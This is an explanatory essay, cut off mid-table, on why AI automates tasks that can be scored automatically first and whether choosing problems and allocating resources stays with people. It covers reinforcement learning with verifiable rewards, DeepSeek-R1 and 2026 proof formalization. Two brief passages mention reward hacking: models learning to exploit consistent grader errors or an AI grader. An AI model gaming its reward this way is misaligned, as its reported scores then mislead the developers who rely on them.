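# Which knowledge work stays with people as AI automates tasks that can be graded

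## What makes a task graded or ungraded

Artificial intelligence (AI) has moved unevenly through knowledge work such as research, law, finance and management. It improves fastest where a computer can score the result, as with a mathematics problem or a piece of code. Since 2025, engineers and economists have debated whether people will keep the work that computers can't score, especially choosing which problems matter and deciding where money, time and computing power go. One recent source of the grading label is a July 2026 career essay by Phil Chen, a former engineer at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Michalewski (2026), in *Career in the age of AI agents*, Chen argued that the valuable work of the coming decade is whatever nobody can check while a model is training.

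A *graded task* is one whose result someone can score cheaply and repeatedly against an agreed standard. An *ungraded task* cannot be scored this way because feedback is slow, applies to a single case, costs too much or is disputed.

Several other words have narrower meanings in this debate than in ordinary speech. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as a worker's capability for performing tasks. A job is the set of tasks that one person does for pay. Automation means that a machine takes over a task a person used to do, so a job can lose several of its tasks and survive. Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, and it does not forecast job losses. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) points out that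 employment also depends on whether the wages saved cover the cost of building the system, and on how much demand grows once the output gets cheaper. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times and adjusting it towards the attempts that score well.

### From written rules to automatic scores

Researchers were trying to predict automation from the nature of the task before today's AI existed. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) described work as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could perform. They used the word "routine" for tasks a computer could do by following explicit programmed rules. The term does not imply that the work is boring or low-status. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line counts as routine, and so does much of bookkeeping, because a programmer can write down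 in advance what to do in every contingency. Driving through city traffic and reading messy handwriting on a cheque did not count, though most adults do both without much effort.

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" models output as Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β, where L_R is routine labour, L_N is nonroutine labour, C is computer capital and β is a number between 0 and 1. Because C is added to L_R, computers replace routine workers directly, and the pay for a unit of routine work falls with the price of computing. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket, so cheaper computing makes each nonroutine worker more productive. American data for 1960 to 1998 fit the model fairly well. From the 1970s, labour moved from routine to nonroutine tasks, mostly in the industries that were computerising fastest. The model can account for about 60% of the estimated shift in relative demand towards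 college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

Computers could not do many tasks because a programmer cannot write code for a rule that nobody can state. People recognise faces, ride bicycles and sense that an argument is going wrong without being able to state the rules they follow. Autor and his co-authors quoted the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this, "We can know more than we can tell", and in 2014 Autor named the problem in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. He concluded that tasks calling for flexibility, judgement and common sense would be the hardest to automate. He also described two ways round the paradox. One is to simplify the surroundings until rules suffice, as a factory does for its robots. The other is machine learning, in which a program infers a pattern from many examples and no programmer has to spell it out. The 2003 paper mentioned neural networks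 only in a footnote, as a technology that had so far played little part in the computer revolution, and in 2014 Autor still found the results of machine learning uneven.

Andrej Karpathy, who helped to found OpenAI and later ran Tesla's AI work, argues in the November 2025 blog post *Verifiability* that the best predictor of whether a computer will take over a task is now whether someone can verify the result. In the 1980s, it was whether someone could specify the task as a mechanical procedure. Engineers now set an objective and let a search procedure adjust a neural network until it does well against that objective, so nobody has to know what rules the finished network follows. Automation therefore depends on how far a model can practise the task, and Karpathy gives three conditions for practice. The environment must be resettable, so that the model can begin a new attempt; efficient, so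 that it can make a great many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score any attempt.

The argument rests mainly on the fact that verifying a result requires less than specifying how to produce it. Nobody can write out the rules for finding a strong chess move, but a few lines of code can determine who won the game. Where explicit rules do exist, a program can apply them and compare results, so nearly every routine task in the 2003 sense is also verifiable. Karpathy's criterion therefore covers nearly all of those tasks and much of what Polanyi's paradox had protected from automation. For example, no one can state the rules for reading a handwritten cheque, but banks can test a program on the many cheques whose amounts they already know. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) draws a similar boundary between the measurable and the non-measurable,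 and adds that neither a task's prestige nor the years of training behind it protect it from automation.

Karpathy's post offers a rule of thumb without data. A model may do an unverifiable task well because ability carries over from tasks it has practised, or because it imitates people. Karpathy treats the carryover as something to hope for and imitation as the weaker method, but he doesn't show that unverifiable tasks are safe from automation.

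### Four things that "verifiable" can mean

Tasks can often be graded in one sense but not in another. *AI came for work that is easy to grade* (Neely, 2026) summarises an argument by Robert Peake, a software engineer and poet, who asks two questions about any task: can a machine check the output, and do people agree on what good looks like? Code does well on both. Parenting matters enormously, but nobody can grade it. A program can check whether a poem keeps to its form, but not whether it is any good. Besides Peake's two questions, it also matters whether somebody already knows the answer and whether events will eventually reveal it.

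A known answer makes grading easy when the answer is short, because a program can compare a submission with it. It helps much less when the work is an argument. Examiners know that the theorem in an olympiad question is true, but they still have to read every contestant's proof to mark it. A program can sometimes check work even when nobody knows the answer, so graded work need not be work that people have already done. For example, a program can test a proposed pair of factors of a very large number by multiplying them. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language, will accept a correct proof of a statement that no one had proved before.

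Whether experts agree on what counts as good work is separate from whether a program can check it. A news site can count clicks on a headline within minutes across millions of readers, which satisfies all three of Karpathy's conditions, while its own editors dispute whether clicks have anything to do with good journalism. The same editors may agree closely on which of two drafts is clearer, even if no program reproduces their verdict. Engineers try to capture this kind of agreement in a rubric, a written list of criteria that another AI model applies, but the results are disputed.

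Some tasks can be graded only after a long wait. A forecast of a company's profit in five years can eventually be checked against the actual profit, but only once, and its accuracy will depend on luck and competitors' actions as well as the quality of the forecast. The result could in principle serve as a reward, but a model would need thousands of tries and cannot replay the five years.

### When the check happens

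It matters when a task can be checked, as well as what kind of check is used. A *training-time check* is an automatic score that lets a model practise the task while it is learning. A *delivery-time check* is an inspection of one finished piece of work by whoever will use it. Karpathy's conditions concern training-time checks, but delivery-time checks matter to someone deciding whether to rely on a machine's work.

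A couple who commission a wedding poem know within a minute whether they like it, but no program can replace their judgment over a hundred thousand practice attempts. The task can therefore be checked at delivery but not during training. Predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence is the opposite. Developers can score a model's predictions as often as necessary against the many measured structures that laboratories have published. But a biologist who receives a prediction for a new protein cannot tell by looking whether it is right, and measuring the real structure may take months.

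Catalini and colleagues build an economic theory on a similar split. On one side they put the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. On the other they put the cost for a person to verify the output, which the limits of human time and attention keep from falling nearly as fast. Crossing the two gives four zones:

| | People can afford to verify | People cannot afford to verify |
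|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
| Hard to automate | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

On this account, chatbots, image generators and short bursts of code spread first because a person could check their output in seconds. The account fits only loosely with training-time and delivery-time checks, since a training score is just one of the things that make automation cheaper. A firm may have strong reasons to automate the work in the top right-hand cell, and if it does, nobody will be able to say whether the machine does it well.

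### An analyst's week

An analyst at an investment fund does many kinds of work. In one week, she might reconcile a set of accounts, build a financial model of a company, write a memo recommending that the fund buy its shares, choose which companies to study next quarter, and divide a research budget among them. These tasks can be roughly sorted as follows.

| Task | Known answer | Automatic check | Experts agree on quality | Later events settle it |
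|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling accounts | Usually, in the records | Yes | Yes | No need to wait |
| Building a financial model | For past years only | For formulas and past figures | On structure, less on assumptions | Partly, as results come in |
| Writing the memo | No | For figures and sources | On clarity more than insight | For the recommendation only |
| Choosing which firms to study | No | No | Often not | Slowly, mixed with luck |
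| Splitting the research budget | No | No | Rarely | Hardly at all |

Reconciling accounts means matching two sets of records until every difference is explained. A developer can generate thousands of ledgers, plant errors in them and score a model on how many it finds. The analyst's manager can check the finished job quickly by seeing whether the totals agree. These checks can still miss problems, because two errors can cancel out and it may take a phone call to establish whether an odd payment is a timing difference or fraud.

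Neely places financial models nearer to the code end of the range than most people in the profession would like, which seems right for the mechanics. A program can confirm that the balance sheet balances and that last year's figures match the published accounts, but these checks don't test the assumptions. A standard formula values a company at next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the discount rate and the long-run growth rate. With a cash flow of $100 million and a discount rate of 9%, the company is worth about $1.67 billion if growth is 3% and $2 billion if growth is 4%. Both spreadsheets pass every mechanical test, but the 20% difference in value may determine the investment decision.

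The fund's manager can check the memo fairly well when it is delivered, since she can tell in ten minutes whether it is clear and answers her question. But she can't tell that quickly whether the recommendation is right, because that depends on the same doubtful growth rate and on what happens next year.

Choosing which firms to study is *problem selection*, deciding which questions are worth working on. Someone could partly score it by comparing the firms she chose with those she passed over, since their share prices are public. But nobody can tell from the prices what she would have found by studying the other firms, and a few dozen choices a year is a tiny sample given how noisy the market is. Splitting the budget is *resource allocation*, deciding how much each project gets. This is harder to score because nobody observes what another split would have produced, and colleagues may disagree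 about whether the money is for, say, returns this year or training junior staff.

Tasks in a working week vary in how easily they can be graded. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink estimated such differences for 17,951 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They had an AI model rate how feasible it would be to train AI on each task by reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a human body scored zero. The model rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including how objectively a grader can verify the result, how soon and in how much detail feedback arrives, and whether the work leaves an output that a grader can inspect on its own. A task's index is (S − 1) / 9 × 100, where S is its average over the eight dimensions, so an average of 8 gives 78 and an average of 3 gives 22. The ratings also depend on the occupation, so drafting correspondence is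 rated differently for a legal secretary than for a chief executive.

Payroll and timekeeping clerks, whose work resembles the analyst's reconciliations, score 75. Business and financial occupations average 50, equivalent to about 5.5 on the ten-point scale, which is roughly what one would expect for a week like the analyst's. Two other AI models ranked the occupations almost identically, with correlations of about 0.97. The ratings are therefore stable, but they could still be wrong, because all three models may well make the same mistake about what training can achieve.

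Averaging the ratings can also hide a failed condition. A task must meet all of Karpathy's conditions to give a model something to practise on, but in an average, high ratings can make up for a low one. A task that rates 8 on seven dimensions and 1 on verification would still score 68, only a little below the payroll clerks. Such lopsided cases are probably not the norm, because the eight ratings mostly rise and fall together, with a single underlying factor accounting for 69% of the variation. But verification is among the lowest-scoring dimensions across all occupations, while digital tools and inspectable output score highest, and the analyst's budget follows a somewhat similar pattern. She works it out in a spreadsheet and hands over a page of figures that anyone can read, but nothing on the page helps a reader tell a good split from a bad one.

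## Why AI improves fastest on graded tasks

The claim that AI will automate graded tasks first depends on how much a model can learn from automatic scores. Developers can produce millions of these scores for work like the analyst's reconciliations, but hardly any for work like her budget.

### Learning from scores

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program scores the model's attempts, so training needs no human grader. The model writes many attempts at one problem. The attempts differ because the model picks each word partly at random. The program scores each one, for instance by comparing the final number with an answer key. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and the others less likely. The developer repeats this with new problems, often for thousands of rounds.

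Suppose a model can answer a question such as 17 × 24 in two ways. It can blurt out a number, which in this toy example is always wrong, or it can work through the sum, which always gives the right answer. At the start it works through the sum 25% of the time. Out of 16 attempts, four score 1 and twelve score 0. A widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) turns each score r_i into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

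A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm pushes the model towards attempts with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. With a simple updating rule (a step of size 1 on the log-odds), the first round raises the share of worked answers from 25% to 34%. The share reaches 69% by the fourth round and about 91% by the eighth, without anyone telling the model that working through the sum is the better method.

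If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. Practice therefore works only on problems the model already solves some of the time.

Graders also make mistakes. If a grader marks 10% of attempts wrongly, right answers average 0.9 points and wrong ones 0.1, which is still easy to tell apart. If it marks 40% wrongly, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and telling them apart with the same confidence takes roughly 40 times as many attempts. Random errors make learning slow and expensive but not impossible. Consistent errors are worse because extra attempts only teach the model to exploit them, which is a form of reward hacking.

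### DeepSeek-R1

The best-known published case comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started with a base model, which had learned only by predicting text, and trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The score depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed a set layout, but not on the quality of the reasoning. For coding problems, a program ran the model's code against test cases.

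The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps and made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. If a person had spent ten minutes scoring each one, as the fund manager does with a memo, the scoring would have taken more than 400 working years.

During training, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternative approaches, neither of which Guo and colleagues had taught it to do. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning, typically where it went back over a step.

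Guo and colleagues also reported where the method was hard to apply. Testing a change to a large piece of software took so long that they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering, and DeepSeek-R1 was not much better at it than its predecessor. They hoped to fix this partly by running the tests alongside the training. They could not build a dependable automatic score for writing, so they used human-annotated examples. They also ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because a model can learn to exploit an AI grader if training goes on too long.

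Starting from one base model, one team made large gains where scoring was quick and exact and smaller gains where it was slow. The team also spent most of its effort on mathematics and coding puzzles, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the team chose those tasks largely because they could be scored quickly and exactly, and other developers have the same incentive.

### Learning from human examples

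The main alternative is imitation, in which people write good answers and the algorithm makes those answers more probable. Imitation needs no score, so it works for essays and emails as well as for arithmetic. But somebody has to produce every example, and the model learns the examples' mistakes along with their strengths. Guo and colleagues concluded that a model trained this way is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars". By contrast, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that verifiable rewards can let a system outperform the best people now doing the task.

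A model that imitates thousands of people can probably do better than any one of them, because it can combine knowledge that no single person has, and their individual mistakes partly cancel out. But imitation doesn't reward a model for giving a better answer than any in its examples, whereas training on a score does.

Imitation of human text also came before reinforcement. DeepSeek's base model could answer 15.6% of the AIME questions only because it had learned from a huge quantity of such text. Without it, there would have been few right answers to reinforce. An earlier version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists AIME scores of 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models could already draft a decent letter, which no program can grade reliably, but they failed most questions in a competition that a program can mark instantly.

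Training by imitation made AI useful for some ungraded writing before it was any good at competition mathematics. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that AI learns graded tasks first. Whether a task can be graded predicts how fast models improve at it once developers start large-scale reinforcement learning, but it is a poorer guide to which tasks AI could do first.

### Verifier's law

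In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this pattern in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He proposed that the ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The asymmetry is that some tasks, such as sudokus, are much faster to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and some claims take far longer to check than to make. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a second to propose but would take years to test.

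Wei lists five conditions that make a task trainable. Karpathy's three conditions, published later that year, concern whether a model can practise at all. Wei's are mostly about the quality of the score. Applied to three kinds of work, they come out roughly like this:

| Wei's condition | Competition maths answer | Change to a large program | Essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Mostly | No |
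| Checking takes seconds | Yes | Often not, because the tests must run | No |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, at a cost in computing | Only with AI graders |
| The score closely tracks quality | Yes, though a bad argument can reach the right number | As far as the tests cover the change | Poorly |
| Solutions can be ranked finely | Only by averaging many attempts | Partly, by tests passed | Roughly |

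Wei argues that AI improves fastest on graded tasks because the model learns more per hour. When the conditions hold, a developer can adjust the model many times, and each adjustment carries a lot of information. He gives this as the reason progress has been faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

A score can also guide a search for one answer, without teaching a model a general skill. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates candidate solutions, scores them and keeps improving on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons. The system doesn't need to do well on other hexagon problems, because mathematicians wanted the answer to this one.

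A task can become easier to verify. Checking a competition answer is slow until somebody writes an answer key, and judging a program by reading it is slow until somebody writes good tests. Wei calls this front-loading the work. Writing the key or the tests takes effort once, and every later check is quick.

Wei gives limited evidence for the law. He observes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade were easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks have trouble becoming popular. His sample therefore contains very few hard-to-verify tasks, so nobody can tell from it whether AI did worse on them. He also uses the word "proportional" without having measured the relationship. And because the law covers only tasks that are possible to solve, a defender can explain away any failure by calling the task impossible. Wei also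 predicted that, within a few years, AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions. This forecast is more useful than the law because events can contradict it.

### How use produces more data

Scores matter to the economy as well as to a single training run, because each task that people or machines perform can leave behind data for training the next system. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, built an economic model of this loop. A machine's productivity at task i is

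f_i × D_i^η

where D_i is the stock of data about the task and η is a number between 0 and 1, so that each extra piece of data helps a little less than the one before. The stock grows with everything the economy produces at that task, whether a person or a machine does the work. More data makes the machine more productive, and when it becomes cheaper than a worker the task switches over. The machine's output then adds to the data too. In the meantime, as the three economists put it, workers are training their own replacement.

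The term f_i measures how well data about a task turns into performance. It can also stand for how quickly a unit of output yields usable data, and Farboodi and colleagues mention verifiability and frequent reward signals as reasons why some tasks would be faster than others. A small difference in f_i produces a large difference in timing. In their numerical illustrations η is 0.2, so the machine needs 32 times as much data (2^(1/0.2) = 32) to be equally productive at a task whose f_i is half that of another.

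The share of tasks people do in the long run depends on how easily buyers can substitute the output of one task for that of another. If substitution is fairly limited, machines eventually do almost everything, but the last stretch is slow. The human share shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time and η measures how easily buyers substitute. With η at 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so late in the process the elapsed time must grow 16-fold for the human share to halve. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but workers do them more cheaply at the going price of computing power.

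If buyers can very easily substitute one task for another and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, investment goes to the tasks that already have plenty of data, the rest never catch up, and people keep some of them indefinitely. But data from one task can also help with others. Farboodi and colleagues prove that if a chain of such links, none of them too weak, connects every task to every other, all tasks are automated in the limit, however easily buyers can substitute.

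This is the most careful version of the ordering claim, but it is a theoretical model whose main assumptions nobody has measured. One is that f_i is above zero for every task, so every task produces some useful data. The model therefore excludes the case most relevant to the debate, a task from which a machine can learn nothing however often people do it. Farboodi and colleagues also treat economic productivity as the inverse of a model's statistical error, which they call a "substantial" assumption.

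### Mathematics and software in 2026

Wei's forecast has done best in mathematics. A proof written in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, meets his conditions almost perfectly because the program either accepts or rejects it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by specialists in this kind of proof, reported in October that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

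On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to its model and that each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, very roughly $100 to $1,000. About 42% came with a complete proof checked by computer in Lean. This check visibly improved reliability. OpenAI later withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

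Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians meant by the problem. This can be a small job. One result in the October release, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, has a 199-page paper but a nine-line formal statement, which uses the standard library's definition of the function. Checking those nine lines takes far less work than checking the paper, an extreme case of Wei's asymmetry.

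Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture. Yang (2026) gives the history in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, a Chinese news report. Christopher Sogge posed the conjecture in 1991. It holds that waves can focus very intensely only for a short time, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst moment. Human mathematicians proved the conjecture's two-dimensional case in 2019 and the three-dimensional case of the related Kakeya conjecture in 2025. On October 18, OpenAI's model proved local smoothing in every dimension, and a Lean version followed a day later. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and another central problem, Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension.

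The same announcement included a disproof, also checked in Lean, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a claim about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Hundreds of papers had assumed it. A model that only imitated experts would probably have repeated the consensus, but whether a proof passes a checker doesn't depend on what experts believe.

Other projects put existing mathematics into checkable form. On October 26 the start-up Axiom Math published a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work turned up 34 noteworthy departures from the published record,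 the most serious in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, explain that the project takes a different route there but otherwise follows the human proof. Because the agents already had the overall argument, the project tested their ability to carry out an enormous graded task more than their ability to invent. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had described a similar project, in which the company's model Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

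In software, the equivalent of a Lean proof is a proof that a program cannot misbehave in some specified way. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs have historically taken experts years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Developers already had "fuzz tests" for these libraries, which run a program on huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project converted each test into a formal specification, and Claude then proved that no input up to a set size could cause a crash. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's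 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a model of one type of processor running Linux.

A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, so these proofs cover only the requirements somebody wrote down. Even so, this is a big change from 2025, when slow testing limited how much reinforcement learning DeepSeek could do on software engineering.

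### Who set the problems

People had posed the problems in all these cases. Sogge stated the local smoothing conjecture 35 years before it was proved. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a geometry problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős set in 1946. People had already classified the finite simple groups, and the security proofs started from tests that programmers had written.

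People also set the budgets. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous maths questions that each carry a $1 million prize. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two of them had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on the rest. Executives put the cost of solving one, about the equations of fluid flow, in the "millions of dollars", with roughly 10,000 agents at work. Staff chose the target and decided to spend that much on it.

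This describes how companies divided the work in 2026, and it is weak evidence about what models could do if asked. None of these projects compared a model's choice of problems with a mathematician's. Choosing is also easy when there is a long list of famous open problems that mathematicians agreed decades ago were important. As AI works through that list, choosing good new problems may become a larger share of the job.

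The proofs also left people with work that a checker cannot score. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the October manuscripts as a form of "raw research data", and OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Avigad and colleagues support putting mathematics into Lean on a large scale, but they warn that rushing would waste resources and probably do lasting damage. Lean will accept a library whose definitions are correct but very awkward to build on.

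### What the argument establishes

Put as a chain of premises, the case runs as follows.

1. *Models improve quickly at a task when developers can score many attempts at it accurately.* The DeepSeek results and the mathematics of 2026 support this strongly. The model must already succeed sometimes, and mathematics may also suit today's systems for reasons other than grading, such as the amount of good mathematical writing they can learn from.

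2. *Graded tasks give developers many more accurate scores for the same money.* This is close to true by definition. The open part is how large the gap is for a particular job, which the index by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tries to estimate.

3. *No other method improves ungraded tasks as fast.* This is the weakest link. Imitation made models useful for everyday writing before they could do competition mathematics, and skill from graded practice may carry over.

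4. *Firms automate tasks roughly in the order in which systems become good at them.* This holds only loosely. A firm that performs a perfectly gradable task twice a year may never recover the cost of setting up a system to do it, while a firm that drafts thousands of letters will use an imperfect system today.

If all four hold, AI will tend to take over graded tasks earlier than ungraded ones of similar difficulty. Difficulty matters because some ungraded tasks are easier than graded ones, as writing a thank-you letter is easier than proving a theorem. I am fairly confident in this conclusion for work that people do on a computer and in large volumes, and much less confident elsewhere.

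To conclude that AI will never automate some tasks, rather than automate them later, we must assume that those tasks will never yield enough information for a machine to learn them. Nothing in the argument so far supports that assumption. A noisy score means a machine needs more attempts, perhaps forty times as many, but computing power is getting cheaper. An answer key or a test suite can make a slow check quick. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, most tasks with little data are eventually automated, and people keep some tasks that a machine could already do because the machine would cost more.

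The argument doesn't show that every task will be automated. More attempts help when a score is noisy, but not when people disagree about what it should measure, as the analyst's colleagues may over the purpose of the research budget. Until somebody settles that, a developer has no target to train towards, however much data the fund collects.

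## The case that choosing, checking and answering for work stays with people

Several engineers and economists are hopeful about human work because some tasks are hard to score. They expect machines to carry out more and more tasks while people decide which ones are worth doing, check the results and take responsibility for them. Some think this division of labour will last, while others think it will keep shifting, which is a much easier claim to defend.

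### Chen's interviews

Phil Chen posted "Career advice in the age of AI" on X in early July 2026. According to Sina's Chinese translation, *写给AI时代的年轻人* (2026), he expects models to improve at anything for which somebody can write a loss function, the number that a training algorithm tries to minimize. Most schoolwork is of this kind, because the question is clear and the teacher knows the answer and can mark the result. So school mainly trains people in what machines are about to do well.

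Chen runs a company where AI agents, systems that carry out long jobs with little supervision, write the code. Software firms have long given candidates short programming puzzles and asked senior ones to sketch the design of a large system. Chen found that neither test was much use any more for judging how a person would do the job. His company replaced them with interviews that put the candidate in an unfamiliar setting. The interviewers look at how quickly she understands it, which problems she thinks are worth solving, and how well she solves them within the limits she is given.

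Candidates use agents in these interviews, but Chen still sees very large differences in how much time and how many tokens (the units in which AI companies meter use) they need to reach a solution. The best candidates bring intuition and outside knowledge. They have usually been deep in a project of their own, or have worked at a fast-growing firm with more important problems than people to solve them. Chen concludes that the most important skills of the coming decade will be choosing problems and allocating resources. He doesn't believe even superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, will replace every knowledge worker, because he thinks people will keep an edge in choosing which problems to give it and how much capital to spend on them.

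The interviews support only part of this. They compare people who were all using agents, so they are decent evidence that in 2026 people who chose well got more out of an agent than people who chose poorly. Chen doesn't describe giving the same exercise to an agent that does its own choosing, so the interviews are no evidence of how well one would do. He also gives no figures on whether the candidates who scored well went on to do better work.

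Addy Osmani, who led engineering teams during more than 14 years at Google, builds on Chen's essay in *The Agent-Era Career* (2026). He argues that AI gets good at anything with an answer key, but gives more room than Chen to what happens after the choice. He says engineers should delegate to an agent much as they would to a colleague, by setting the scope, defining what counts as finished, deciding how far to trust it and checking the result. They should give it a lot of freedom on small jobs that are easy to undo and check, and very little where a mistake would be hard to reverse. An agent's approval of its own work doesn't count as a check. Osmani reckons that an agent will quickly produce about 70% of a software feature, and that the remaining 30%, such as unusual cases and the overall design, determines whether the feature is any good.

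Osmani is also more cautious about the future, as he thinks later models may replace much of what knowledge workers do, though not all of it and not overnight. But he expects verification will always be a bottleneck. Both men could be right that the ungraded part of a career is the valuable part at any given time, even if the work in that part changes every year or two.

### Why choosing is hard to score

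The fund analyst who chooses next quarter's companies does the sort of work Chen has in mind. A developer who wanted to train a model on her choices would face several obstacles, some much harder to overcome than others.

One is delay, which Catalini and colleagues measure as feedback latency, the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work was good. For a programming error it can be milliseconds, and for a venture capital investment it is years. Old records help a little, because a developer can test a model by asking it to choose among the start-ups of 1995, whose outcomes are known. But the model has probably read about those outcomes, so a good score may only mean that it remembers which companies became famous.

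Luck makes the delay worse. Suppose that one project in ten succeeds when a fund picks at random from a plausible list, and that a skilled chooser manages 12%. It would take about 1,850 choices to tell her from a random picker with the usual statistical confidence (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real difference). At 20 choices a year, that is more than 90 years. If her success rate were 20%, it would take about 85 choices, or a little over four years. Small differences in choosing skill are therefore almost impossible to detect in a single career. This noise stops developers from training a model to choose well, and it also stops managers from knowing whether their staff choose well.

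Each choice also happens only once. In 2023, for example, Chen turned down offers from Anthropic, which then had about 50 employees, and the coding start-up Cursor, which had two besides its founders. He went to Google DeepMind instead. A year later he turned both down again and joined OpenAI. He thinks he made many of these decisions well, judging by his interests and how he fitted in, though he wishes he had gathered more information first. But nobody can observe the career he would have had at Anthropic, and a friend who cared mainly about money might grade the same decisions quite differently.

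A lot of the relevant context is unwritten. The fund's manager may know that a large client is about to leave, or that a partner will never back a tobacco company, and neither fact is in any file the model can read. This obstacle looks the weakest of the lot. Firms can write things down, and agents that read a company's email and sit in on its meetings will pick up much of the rest. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of automating task i is

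c_A(i) = H_i / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

where H_i stands for how many hard-to-measure details the task depends on, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is the firm's private records. Business strategy has a high H_i, so it is expensive to automate. But everything in the denominator tends to grow.

Disagreement among judges is harder to overcome. According to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, when people compared pieces of work in OpenAI's GDPval, a test built from professional tasks, they agreed on which was better only 70% of the time, against the 50% expected by chance. If everyone applies the same standard imperfectly, 70% agreement implies that each judge is right about 82% of the time, and a developer can average over many judges. If the judges want different things from the work, there is no common standard for averaging to recover. A developer can't tell from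 the agreement rate alone which explanation is right, and in practice both probably play a part.

### Prediction and judgement

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb divide a decision into *prediction*, which is estimating how likely each outcome is, and *judgement*, which is deciding how much each outcome is worth. Better data can settle the prediction but not the judgement.

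Suppose the analyst's fund is considering shares in a company that is waiting for a takeover. An AI model puts the chance of the deal going through at 80%. The shares will rise 30% if it does and fall 50% if it doesn't. One client is saving to retire in 30 years and weighs gains and losses in proportion to their size. Another client, a couple, needs the money in the spring for a deposit on a house. They would welcome a gain, but a loss would mean they couldn't buy the house. Both clients value keeping the money in cash at zero.

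| Client | Deal goes through (80%) | Deal fails (20%) | Expected value of buying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver, 30 years to retirement | +30 | −50 | +14 | Buy |
| Couple who need a deposit | +10 | −100 | −12 | Stay in cash |

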